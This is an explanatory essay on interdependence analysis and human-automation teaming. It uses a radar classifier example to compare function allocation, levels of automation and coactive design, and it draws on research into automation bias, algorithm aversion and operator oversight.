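# How interdependence analysis maps the roles of human operators and automated agents in decision support

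## Background: a person and a machine making one decision

Interdependence analysis is a method for designing work that people and machines share. The designer breaks a task into parts and asks, for each part, who can do it, who could help, and what each party would need to know about the other for the help to be useful. The method comes from robotics, where *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) set it out for teams of people and robots. The same questions arise with decision support systems, software that gathers, sorts or scores information and recommends a judgement or an action to a person who has the authority to decide. Doctors use such systems when they read scans, and armed forces use them to pick out threats in sensor data.

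An automated agent is a machine or program that does part of the work with some independence. It may be a robot, a language-model agent, or a simple program that puts one of two labels on a radar track.

### An operator, a classifier and a screen of aircraft

An operator at a radar screen might have to label each aircraft on it as hostile or non-hostile. An automated classifier processes data on the same aircraft and recommends a label, but the operator decides which label to assign.

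This example has a laboratory counterpart. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, built a simulated radar display on which volunteers sorted moving objects into hostile and non-hostile. Clicking on an object brought up its speed, altitude, origin, weapons, electronic emissions and so on, and the volunteers worked through a decision tree to reach a label. A program used a cruder tree, which lumped together cases that the volunteers' tree kept apart. (The program labelled some objects itself and passed the others to the volunteer, so it never gave advice. Its error rates would be the same if it did.)

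Two rates measure how well a person or machine does this job. The true positive rate is the share of hostile aircraft labelled "hostile", and the false positive rate is the share of non-hostile aircraft wrongly given that label. An operator who follows the volunteers' tree correctly reaches a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. For the program's tree, the rates are 81% and 18%. These figures assume correct use of the rules. People under time pressure fall short of them because, with many objects on the screen, volunteers could make slips, skip branches or run out of time.

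How far an operator should believe a particular label depends on both these rates and how common hostile aircraft are. Suppose that 20 aircraft in 100 are hostile, the proportion that Kaza and colleagues use in their computer simulations. The program then flags about 16 of the 20 hostile aircraft and about 14 of the 80 harmless ones, so nearly half of its alarms are false. The volunteers' tree flags about 17 hostile aircraft and 4 harmless ones, so roughly one in five of its alarms is false. The tree's "hostile" labels are therefore much more reliable, although its true positive rate is only slightly higher (87% against 81%).

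The two possible mistakes are a miss, which labels a hostile aircraft "non-hostile", and a false alarm, which labels a non-hostile aircraft "hostile". Kaza and colleagues give 12 penalty points for a miss, 8 for a false alarm and none for a correct label. Over the same 100 aircraft, the volunteers' tree would receive about 61 points and the program's about 161, including 115 for false alarms.

The costs also determine how sure an operator must be before calling an aircraft hostile. If *p* is the probability that it is hostile, calling it hostile has an expected cost of 8 × (1 − *p*), and calling it non-hostile has an expected cost of 12 × *p*. These are equal at *p* = 8/20 = 0.4. An operator minimizing expected cost should therefore say "hostile" whenever the probability is above 40%, even if the aircraft is more likely to be harmless. That may be sensible if the label only leads someone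 to take a closer look. If it led straight to a missile launch, few people would assign a false alarm a lower cost than a miss. Swapping the two costs raises the threshold to 60%. Someone has to choose these costs before the operator or the classifier assesses any aircraft, because without them no one can judge whether either is accurate enough.

### Passing cases on and keeping watch

A handoff is the transfer of a case, a task or control from one agent to another, along with the accompanying information. In the radar experiment, the program first goes through a whole batch, labels some objects and refers the rest to the operator for a fresh look. The experiment's model is based on the assumption that the operator sees none of the program's evidence and infers nothing from the referral itself. A handoff can therefore consist of only a dot and a request to label it. A designer could send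 more, such as the program's estimate of *p* and the reading that made the case doubtful, but the operator would then need time to take this in and would no longer be giving an independent second opinion.

Referring a case may or may not transfer the authority to decide it. In *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 article on what were then called expert systems, Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally hand over both authority and responsibility. When software offers a solution, the responsibility stays with its user.

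That user is then doing oversight, which means taking responsibility for a machine's output. An operator may watch the labels and step in when one looks wrong. With a veto, each label takes effect unless the operator stops it in time. If the system requires approval, no label takes effect until the operator agrees. The difference between a veto and approval matters most when the operator is distracted or overloaded, because a wrong label then takes effect under a veto, while even a correct label has to wait under an approval rule. Engineers rank these arrangements on levels-of-automation scales, which run from full manual control to full machine control.

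A person may have the right to overrule a machine without being able to use that right well. Woods describes a typical consultation with an expert system. The machine controls which data the user enters, offers a solution and perhaps a justification, and the user accepts or overrides it. Given only those two options, Woods argues, users may drift into rejecting everything, or they may stop deciding at all because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Woods calls this a responsibility-authority double-bind. As the radar example shows, an operator who checks recommendations is also a classifier, sorting right labels from wrong ones with their own error rates. Woods noted in 1985 that researchers knew very little about how well people do this.

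Douer and Meyer (2018) approached the same worry mathematically in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They used information theory to estimate how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the person and how much from the machine, and applied the measure to weapon systems that detect and classify targets. The person's share was often low, even in designs that gave the person major functions. This can happen, for example, when all the information about an event arrives through the machine, so the operator has nothing to check it against. The model assumes stable conditions and full knowledge of how both parties perform, so it is better at showing that a human in the loop can have little influence than at measuring how much influence an operator has in an actual control room.

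### Relying on the machine too much or too little

Reliance means letting a machine's output influence what one does. An operator relies well on a classifier by following it when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. People make both kinds of error, following incorrect outputs and rejecting correct ones.

Automation bias is following wrong machine advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, divides it into two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. At the radar screen, the classifier misses a hostile aircraft and so does the operator. In a commission error, a person follows the aid without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. Here the classifier flags an airliner as hostile and the operator confirms the label, although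 the altitude and identification response on the screen suggest it is not.

Skitka measured both kinds with 80 students, who flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this group that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always correct. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

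Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On the six events with wrong instructions, the aided students followed the instructions an average of 3.92 times, and only one of them never did. Overconfidence in the aid does not seem to explain this, because on average the students thought it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

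Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the prompts helped more on the ordinary events than they hurt on the other twelve. Skitka's score counts every event equally, however. If the aid's rare failures fell on the most dangerous cases, the same behaviour could produce a net loss. The participants were also undergraduates earning course credit, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to trained operators.

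The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of machine advice that is correct. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their studies, people chose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Choosing a forecaster is different from rejecting a single label, but operators could react similarly to the radar classifier. Nearly half of its alarms are false, so an operator would see many mistakes and might start to dismiss correct alarms too.

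A simple remedy for one of these two failings can make the other worse. A warning to trust the classifier less would presumably cut commission errors, but it would also lead the operator to reject more correct labels.

### Solo and duet

The error rates above describe the operator and the classifier separately, so they do not show how well the two will do together. Woods proposed treating the person and the machine as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and designing and measuring the performance of that unit so that the pair does better than either could alone. He warned that a badly coupled pair may do no better than the machine alone, or even worse. Woods also concluded that a machine should help its user reach a decision rather than simply recommend one, a view that many builders of recommender software would dispute.

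The related idea of joint activity describes the work itself. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) uses the term whenever more than one agent, human or machine, contributes to a task. Johnson and colleagues also require that what each party does depends on what the other does, a condition that is important for design.

They take this from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who studied conversation. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) imagines playing one part of a Mozart duet twice on an electronic keyboard, once alone and once while a friend plays the other part. Someone who heard only Clark's part through earphones might notice no difference. But a solo player decides when to begin, how fast to go and when to slow down, while duet players have to settle these things together. Clark calls the solo performance an autonomous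 action and the part in the duet a participatory one.

One operator labels thirty aircraft alone, and another labels only the nine that a classifier has referred. Both may make the same clicks on those nine. But a list of tasks would not show that the second operator has reason to wonder why the classifier referred these nine, whether the other twenty-one can safely be ignored, and what the classifier will do with the next batch.

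The analogy is limited because Clark was writing about people. In another work, *Social Actions, Social Commitments*, he defines joint activities by the goals that participants believe they share, and a radar classifier has no such beliefs. The analogy still applies to the dependence between the person's actions and the machine's, which a designer can work on without deciding whether software has goals.

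### What to decide first

Designers disagree about where to start. A long tradition in engineering starts with functions. The designer assigns each job, from collecting and interpreting the radar data to choosing a label and acting on it, to the operator or the classifier. Johnson and colleagues object that assignment alone leaves out coordination, because it treats each job as independent of the others. They would start with how the operator and the classifier depend on each other, and ask what each must be able to see, anticipate and influence in the other. Kaza and colleagues start with the individual aircraft. Their program uses measured error rates to choose which ones merit an operator's limited time, and it labels the rest itself.

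A designer could first decide who performs each function, how the operator and the classifier depend on each other, or which aircraft go to whom. A finished system needs some answer to all three questions, but starting with different ones can lead to quite different radar screens.

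## First view: assign each function to the person or the machine

In function allocation, engineers list what a system has to do, compare how well a person and a machine would do each item, and assign it to the better of the two. The approach is based on the observation that people and machines are good at different things. It appeals to people running projects because it produces one list of things to build and another of things to train people for.

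### Fitts's list

The idea goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. One page compares people with "present-day machines" in eleven short statements. According to this list, people were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computing), and doing many things at once. Later engineers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

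Engineers still use the list despite decades of criticism. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, argue that it has lasted because it is a good rough theory of what people end up automating. Machines take over fast, precise and repetitive work, while people keep diagnosis and planning. Rival methods cover more considerations but, in their view, often fail to tell engineers whether to automate a given function. De Winter and Dodou also point out that later users dropped the report's cautions. Fitts and his co-authors had written that they could not foresee what machines people would build, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills mattered too. By 1962, Fitts himself was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

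If a designer applies the list literally to the radar screen, the program should work down the decision tree, because the list assigns deduction to machines. It should also use the volunteers' more accurate tree, which it would follow without slips or skipped branches. The operator would keep only the aircraft that no rule covers. Several critics pointed out that a machine can do any task that someone can describe exactly, so the better engineers understand a function, the less reason they have to leave it with a person. De Winter and Dodou answer that the human half of the list consists of abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. They concede that some of the eleven statements no longer hold. For example, no machine could reason inductively in 1951, but a classifier that learns from past radar tracks does.

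### Ten levels and four stages

A two-column list forces a choice between person and machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, needed something in between. They were studying underwater robots under remote control, and did not think that anyone could yet build one that worked alone. So they set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. Engineers usually meet the scale in a shortened form, which would look like this at the radar screen:

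| Level | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator labels every aircraft |
| 2 | Lists all the possible labels |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one label |
| 5 | Applies that label if the operator approves |
| 6 | Applies it unless the operator vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Applies it, then always tells the operator |
| 8 | Applies it, and tells the operator only on request |
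| 9 | Applies it, and decides whether to tell the operator |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the operator |

Levels 2 and 3 are not useful here because an aircraft can receive only two labels. Listing both gives the operator no information, and shortening the list leaves one label, which is already a recommendation. The program in Kaza and colleagues' experiment works at level 7 or above on the objects it labels itself and at level 1 on those it refers, so no single level describes it.

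*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that Sheridan and Verplank wrote the scale for "a single elemental decisive step". Labelling an aircraft takes several steps. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages of such work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting.

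Their model also changes how a designer chooses levels of automation. The designer first predicts how a proposed set of levels will affect the operator's workload, situational awareness, willingness to keep checking the automation, and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be. This differs greatly from giving each job to whichever performs it better, and it already takes into account some of the objections people still raise against function allocation.

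A designer might compare these two profiles for the radar screen:

| Stage | Sorted display | Labels with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | High: software collects speed, altitude, origin and so on | High: the same |
| Analysing | Medium: the program estimates *p* and puts the likeliest threats at the top | High: the program estimates *p* and compares it with the threshold |
| Choosing | Level 1: the operator picks the label | Level 6: the program picks it, and the operator has a few seconds to object |
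| Acting | Low: the operator enters the label | High: the label goes out to other crews when the time is up |

With the sorted display, the operator still has to judge every aircraft. Given enough time, the operator could match the accuracy of the volunteers' tree. The risk is that the operator runs out of time before reaching the aircraft at the bottom of the list.

With the veto, an operator who does nothing accepts all of the program's mistakes, so the operator's job is to find and reverse as many as possible. False alarms are fairly easy to find because they make up nearly half of the "hostile" labels. The four hostile aircraft that the program misses are much harder to find because they are among about 69 aircraft labeled "non-hostile" and look like the rest. To find them, the operator would have to recheck nearly every aircraft, which is as much work as using the sorted display, but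 with a time limit.

The 2000 model's criteria seem to favour the sorted display here, at least while the operator can keep up. The program is not reliable enough to label aircraft by default, and regular labelling keeps the operator in practice. If the program were more reliable, or if the labels only prompted a closer look, the veto might be better.

### Changing the level during the work

A sorted display may work well for ten aircraft but be useless for fifty. One way to handle this is to let the level of automation change during the work. The engineer Rouse, quoted by de Winter and Dodou, asked why a function should belong strictly to the person or the machine when either could often do it acceptably.

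Engineers have given this idea many names, including adaptive automation, adjustable autonomy, sliding autonomy and dynamic task allocation. They use the names loosely, but it matters in practice who makes the change. The operator raises or lowers the level of automation in an adjustable system, while software does so in an adaptive one, in response to a trigger such as a rise in the number of aircraft, a fall in the operator's accuracy, or a physiological sign of overload. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-automation interaction research*, trace the origins of adaptive automation and review the methods for classifying an operator's state, which physiological triggers depend on.

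At the radar screen, the program might leave all the labelling to the operator when there are fifteen or fewer aircraft. Above that number, it would label objects itself unless the operator vetoed the label. An overloaded operator would not have to find time to ask for help, but would have to notice the switch, because an object left untouched would soon get a label instead of staying unlabelled.

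Triggers can also be wrong. De Winter and Dodou describe an in-car system that estimated a driver's workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, and delayed messages accordingly. They question whether such calculations hold outside the laboratory, where many other things affect a driver. Johnson and colleagues raise the more basic objection that these schemes change assignments more often but still deal mainly with who holds which task and who has the authority to act.

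### The jobs that automation creates

Designers who allocate functions tend to assume that a machine can take over a job without changing the rest of the work, an assumption critics call the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a table of who does what misses automation's most important effects.

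When a program takes over the labelling at the radar screen, it removes some of the operator's duties but also creates new ones. The operator has to learn where the program tends to go wrong, notice when conditions have changed, and decide which labels to check. Nobody did these jobs before, so a designer comparing people with machines would probably not have listed them. Dekker and Woods would ask how to make people and machines work well together instead of asking who does what.

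In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial process control, Bainbridge (1983) had already described how such jobs affect the people who hold them. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to get rid of them. The designer automates whatever is possible and leaves the operator with the remaining tasks, an arbitrary set that nobody chose to suit human strengths.

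These tasks are mostly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be out of practice when the plant behaves strangely. It also requires knowing the current state of the process. Bainbridge reports that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm doesn't have that time to prepare.

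Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Checking the computer's decisions may be harder still. A company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. If the computer takes more into account and works faster, the operator cannot follow it in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. The radar example partly avoids this problem because the volunteers' tree is more accurate than the program's, but a better classifier would reintroduce it. Bainbridge also cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a system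 performed worse with computer help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. An operator with a veto who re-sorts every aircraft is in much the same position.

Bainbridge's suggestions for reducing these problems while keeping automation include a period of manual control in every shift, simulator practice, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed that operators can follow, even if this reduces efficiency somewhat. She thought that the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would rarely have to step in. She bases much of the paper on reasoning from scattered studies, and how serious each problem is will depend on the plant.

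### What a level leaves the designer to guess

Suppose a customer orders a radar classifier at level 6. The programmers know that it must label aircraft and allow a veto. They do not know how long the veto should last, whether to show the operator the estimate of *p* or the reading behind it, or how the operator can tell when the program has stopped working properly. Johnson and colleagues found a similar gap in the 1978 table. At level 6 the computer informs the person in time to stop it, but the table includes no function for stopping.

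They also doubt that the numbers form a ranking. A computer that only offers options is low on the scale, but it may have most of the influence if it filters those options and the person has no other source. The sorted display is a mild case of this, because the operator makes every decision but the sorting determines which aircraft a busy operator reaches.

"Fully autonomous" also means little until someone defines the task. The robot cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition in which vehicles had to navigate a course on their own, could be fully autonomous on the course and still be unable to fetch groceries. Some entries could follow a road but not handle traffic. Johnson and colleagues note that one could call these cars semi-autonomous, or define the task as following an empty road and call them fully autonomous.

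In a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich again argued against levels of automation. According to Kaber's summary in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), they offered coactive design as the alternative, with interdependence analysis to work out what designers should automate.

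### The 2018 debate

Kaber, who had helped to draw up one of the scales, wrote the opening article of the special issue and conceded a good deal in it. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists criticisms that he repeated, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes and may not address the right design question. As a remedy, he proposed giving designers a more detailed description of each level, covering how people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation are likely to change in both normal and abnormal conditions.

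In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning report that Kaber argued for keeping the levels because the models are handy and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. They reply that a model that predicts poorly is not very handy, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a failing theory.

Jamieson and Skraaning draw partly on an earlier review of 18 experiments, only four of which used participants other than students. They add to these four an experiment of their own with licensed nuclear operators. On routine performance of the main task, more automation went with better results in one of the five experiments, worse results in another and no trend in the other three. Five experiments on very different jobs cannot show that the level of automation never matters, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions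 may hold for simple work. The predictions might therefore hold for volunteers sorting dots on a simulated radar display but fail for an air-defence crew.

Defenders of allocation can answer that its founders knew about most of these problems. The 1951 report urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down. It warned that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose skill, and recommended active roles for operators. De Winter and Dodou find it ironic that researchers presented these points as discoveries decades later. This is a better defense of the report than of its list, because an engineer who uses only the list's eleven statements will not see the warnings.

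Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the levels by treating the choice among them as a trade-off. The stages and levels together give a system's overall degree of automation. A higher degree tends to help while the automation works and to hurt when it fails, so the designer has to decide how much of the benefit to give up to reduce the harm. Experiments can test this prediction, but the results that Jamieson and Skraaning collected from professionals give it little support so far.

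Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describes a similar conflict, which she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be able to take over. In the 2018 debate she argued that levels of automation were useful but that designers needed a broader model. Her own oversight model, the subject of *From Here to Autonomy*, treats the level as one of several design choices, along with others such as the interface. She also has evidence that the level matters. In an experiment she and Kiris published in 1995, full automation had the lowest percentage correct of five arrangements ranging from manual control to full automation, according to MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation*.

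By 2019 Kaber was suggesting that designers use the rival methods at different stages. They would apply a scale of levels while a system is still a concept, to see which allocations are feasible, then use coactive design for detailed design and prototype testing. Both sides could probably accept this, though he did not base the proposed order on trying it in a project. Sheridan, who was less hopeful about any method, thought that a science of function allocation might be unachievable and that the design of large systems would remain mostly "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

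### Regulators and buyers

The levels remained in use after the debate, and Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) still describe automation with the 2000 model's types and ten levels. The levels seem to work best as shorthand among people who are not designing the system. The best-known example is the standard for road vehicles from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). A level 1 car controls either steering or speed, and a level 2 car controls both. Levels can provide the cutoffs that laws need. According to *Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), the US road safety regulator adopted these categories, and in 2020 level 2 was the highest level that many US states allowed without formal regulation.

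Canellas and Haga think that SAE International's levels of driving automation have helped to cause deaths. At level 2, the driver does whatever the car does not, supervises it at all times, and takes over immediately when necessary. They compare this to working with a teammate who has all the instructions and may stop at any moment without warning, leaving their human partner at fault for any failure that follows. They base their argument on decades of research into how badly people monitor machines, not on a comparison of crash rates. SAE International describes the levels as a classification that imposes no requirements.

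Aviation regulators do without levels of automation. Kaliardos (2022), of the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains in *Enough Fluff* that specialists who approve an aircraft design may examine hundreds of separate functions, and that levels would hide the details they need. Several airlines wrote levels into their policies for pilots, but Jamieson and Skraaning cite an official report that the airlines later dropped the rigid definitions. Pilots switch autopilot features on and off in combinations that do not fit a ranked order.

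A buyer could use a level as a minimum condition. An air force that specifies level 5 for choosing labels rules out any product that applies a label unless someone objects, and it can test for this before paying. Rules that require a human in or on the loop set a similar condition. The air force should not rely on the supplier's stated level alone. Under the SAE standard, manufacturers assign levels to their own products according to what they intended to build, and nobody has to measure anything. The contract would also have to state acceptable error rates, what the operator sees before approving a label, and how many aircraft one operator can be expected to handle.

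## Second view: design how the person and the machine depend on each other

Coactive design, Johnson and colleagues' method, starts with questions that a level of automation does not answer, such as what the operator should be able to see and change. The designer first decides how the person and the machine should depend on each other, then builds automation that makes this possible.

### From joint systems to team players

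Coactive design builds on two older ideas: the joint cognitive system, which Woods developed with the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, and Clark's account of joint activity. Neither was a specification, but *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) came closer to one by naming two properties that designers should build in from the start. Observability lets users see what the automation is doing and will do next, and directability lets them redirect it when they see a need to step in.

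In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) worked out what people need to act jointly and asked how much of it a machine could supply. People who act jointly enter into a Basic Compact, the paper's term for a usually tacit agreement to work together. Each party gives up some short-term goals, helps to repair misunderstandings, and signals before dropping out. Drivers in traffic have such a compact, and one who is rushing someone to hospital may turn on the emergency lights to warn the others not to expect normal driving.

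The parties must also be able to predict and direct each other, and they need common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. A shared screen does not guarantee common ground. At an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large common display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether one staff member had noticed it and called to check. Similarly, a radar program that puts a red ring round an aircraft cannot detect whether the operator has noticed it unless the program also records whether the operator has opened that aircraft's data.

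Klein and colleagues turned these requirements into ten challenges for people who build automated agents. Johnson and colleagues later showed that eight of them come down to three demands on a designer:

- **Observability:** the agent has to reveal its status and intentions, interpret the signals of others, and help direct attention to what matters.
- **Predictability:** it has to keep to the compact, work from an adequate model of the other parties, and behave regularly enough for them to plan around it.
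- **Directability:** it has to accept direction and take part in negotiating goals.

The other two challenges are to build planning software that treats every plan as provisional and open to discussion, and to limit the effort that coordination takes. The first idea runs through all of coactive design, but coactive design has much less to offer on the second.

### More than a missing ability

Johnson and colleagues distinguish dependence from interdependence. A party is dependent when it lacks some capacity that a task requires, and capacity includes knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as time. Interdependence, as they define it, consists of the relationships through which parties who work together handle such dependencies. These relationships complement each other, and the help they provide may be necessary (hard) or merely useful (soft). Engineers often take interdependence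 to mean that each party lacks something the other has, which Johnson and colleagues call dependence.

A rule can make one party depend on the other even when no capacity is missing. A program that labels aircraft well still needs the operator if regulations require the operator's approval. The relationship also has to work from both sides. For example, a warning from the program doesn't help an operator who has no time to read it.

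Relationships can create further dependencies. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who needs a guide dog to get around and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. At the radar screen, an operator who is short of time may let the program choose which aircraft to refer. The operator then needs to know how the program chooses and needs a way to correct bad choices. A list of missing abilities would include the shortage of time but omit both of these new needs.

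### Required help and optional help

Interdependence is "hard" when one party cannot do the work without the other. An operator cannot label aircraft from raw radar returns, so software has to turn the returns into tracks with a speed and an altitude. Kaza and colleagues' program uses a cruder decision tree, so a person has to make the distinctions that it cannot.

Soft interdependence covers help that a party could do without. An operator with ten aircraft can label them all without help, but may work faster if the program sorts them, and more reliably if it flags a change in an aircraft's identification response. The operator can also help the program, for example by entering that storms have diverted several airliners, so that it stops treating their routes as suspicious. Johnson and colleagues suspect that how teams handle soft interdependence often separates great ones from good ones,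 though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result.

The same help can change from soft to hard during a shift. Capacity includes time, so an operator who finds automated sorting convenient with ten aircraft may need it with fifty, when there isn't time to label them all. A designer who provided only the help required on a quiet day would have left the sorting out.

### Seeing, anticipating and influencing

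Observability, predictability and directability apply in both directions. At the radar screen, they might lead to requirements like these:

| | What the operator needs from the program | What the program needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | The reading behind a label, and a notice when a data feed stops | A record of which aircraft the operator has opened |
| Predictability | A stable rule for which aircraft it refers | An estimate of which aircraft the operator will reach in time |
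| Directability | A way to correct one label or take over a whole group | A way to draw attention to an urgent aircraft |

Without observability, problems can build up unnoticed. Klein and colleagues describe cockpit automation that compensates for ice on a wing without giving the crew any sign. When the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may take over too late or unprepared. A radar program could fail in a similar way if one of its data feeds stopped and it kept labelling aircraft from the remaining data. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm, but a fixed threshold tends to set it off too early or too late.

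People have trouble planning around a machine when they can't predict what it will do. Flight management systems have sometimes left airline pilots baffled about what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Greater adaptability can make this worse, because operators may hesitate to adapt to a system that keeps adapting to them. For example, a radar program that rations the operator's time across each batch of aircraft might refer one aircraft to the operator, then label a similar one itself in the next batch. Both choices could be sensible, but the operator would have trouble learning which aircraft the program classifies with low confidence.

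Without directability, a person can notice a mistake and still be unable to correct it. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen in which all three properties were limited. Scientists working with a robot in a desert could not watch it carry out their commands, did not always understand its decisions, and had no authority over actions that only the robot could perform.

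Johnson and colleagues recommend that designers provide enough of each of these properties to support the chosen relationships, rather than as much as possible, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### State, structure, skills and strategy

*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) divides teamwork into four facets. State and structure create interdependence, and a team uses skills and strategy to manage it.

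State is the past and present situation, including the condition of the team. It creates interdependence because the parties have different information. For example, the program has each aircraft's speed and altitude, while the operator may have just heard by phone that an exercise has started.

Structure is the way the work and the team are organized. Johnson and Vera borrow three patterns of interdependence from the organization theorist James Thompson. In pooled interdependence, the operator and the program each label their own share of the aircraft, and their results are added together. In sequential interdependence, the operator has to wait for the program to refer some aircraft. In reciprocal interdependence, the operator's corrections also change what the program refers next. Levels of automation also belong under structure because they describe options for organizing a team, so they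 keep a small place in coactive design.

Skills are mechanisms for coordinating, such as a display of the program's estimate or a button for correcting a label. Strategy is deciding when to use them. An alert about a doubtful aircraft may be welcome when the operator has two aircraft left but harmful when the operator is handling a more urgent one. Johnson and Vera complain that most systems leave strategy entirely to people and send alerts regardless of what the recipient is doing.

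### Build the automation around the interaction

Engineers commonly develop the automation first, and its abilities then determine how people can interact with it. Johnson and Vera want to reverse this, so that the interdependence in the work determines what the automation must be able to do. A 2011 paper by Johnson and colleagues already had this principle in its title, which ends with "Interdependence Must Shape Autonomy".

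The argument for this view is that choices made while building a program limit what anyone can do with it later. If a classifier outputs only "hostile" or "non-hostile", an interface designer has no estimate of *p* to display and cannot rank the doubtful cases. If the operator needs to know why an aircraft was hard to label, the programmers may have to choose a different kind of classifier, or at least make this one record its steps.

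NASA had to redesign its planning software for the Mars Exploration Rovers for this kind of reason. Engineers entered the day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a "Plan All" button. The software rearranged everything to fit in as much science as possible, and the engineers found the resulting plan very hard to check or change. They also could not express every constraint as the scientists meant it. The engineers nicknamed the software "the blender", and the mission almost dropped it before the rovers landed.

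The engineers first asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction added this feature, but after watching the planning they concluded that it was the wrong solution. They worked with the programmers on a new algorithm that still optimized the plan but moved the engineers' activities as little as possible. According to Johnson and Vera, the engineers could then produce plans much faster than anyone had expected, and several later missions used the software.

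The case supports the claim that a better interface is sometimes not enough, because the specialists had to change the algorithm's goal. It gives less support to analysing interdependence before building anything, since they found the problem by watching people struggle with a finished system. The account also comes from an insider, as Vera had led work on NASA's mission software, and it gives no planning times.

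Another of their examples holds up less well today. In 2019 they contrasted Tesla, which had designed its autopilot around a driver and was selling cars, with Waymo, which had designed the driver out and did not yet have a commercial product. Waymo has since carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Designing the person out can evidently work for at least some jobs, so designers should consider that option too.

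### What coordination costs

Coordination takes time and attention that could have gone into the work itself. Klein and colleagues warned that these demands can easily become excessive, and made controlling them their tenth challenge. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their 2014 paper does not directly address this challenge. They say only that interdependence analysis helps designers concentrate where it is most likely to improve performance.

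A rough calculation shows how much this could matter at the radar screen. Suppose an operator has two minutes and needs ten seconds to label an aircraft, which is enough time for twelve. If reading the program's explanation adds three seconds per aircraft, the operator reaches only nine, and the other three keep the program's labels. Under the penalties used earlier, the program's labels lose about 1.6 points per aircraft on average, and labels from the volunteers' tree lose about 0.6. Leaving three more aircraft to the program therefore loses about three points. To make up for this, the explanations would have to save a third of a point on each of the nine, which is more than half of the 0.6 points lost to the operator's mistakes.

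The times are invented, and the calculation treats all aircraft as equally difficult. An explanation that led the operator straight to the doubtful reading might save time. But even a designer who knows an explanation would help needs some estimate of this kind before adding it.

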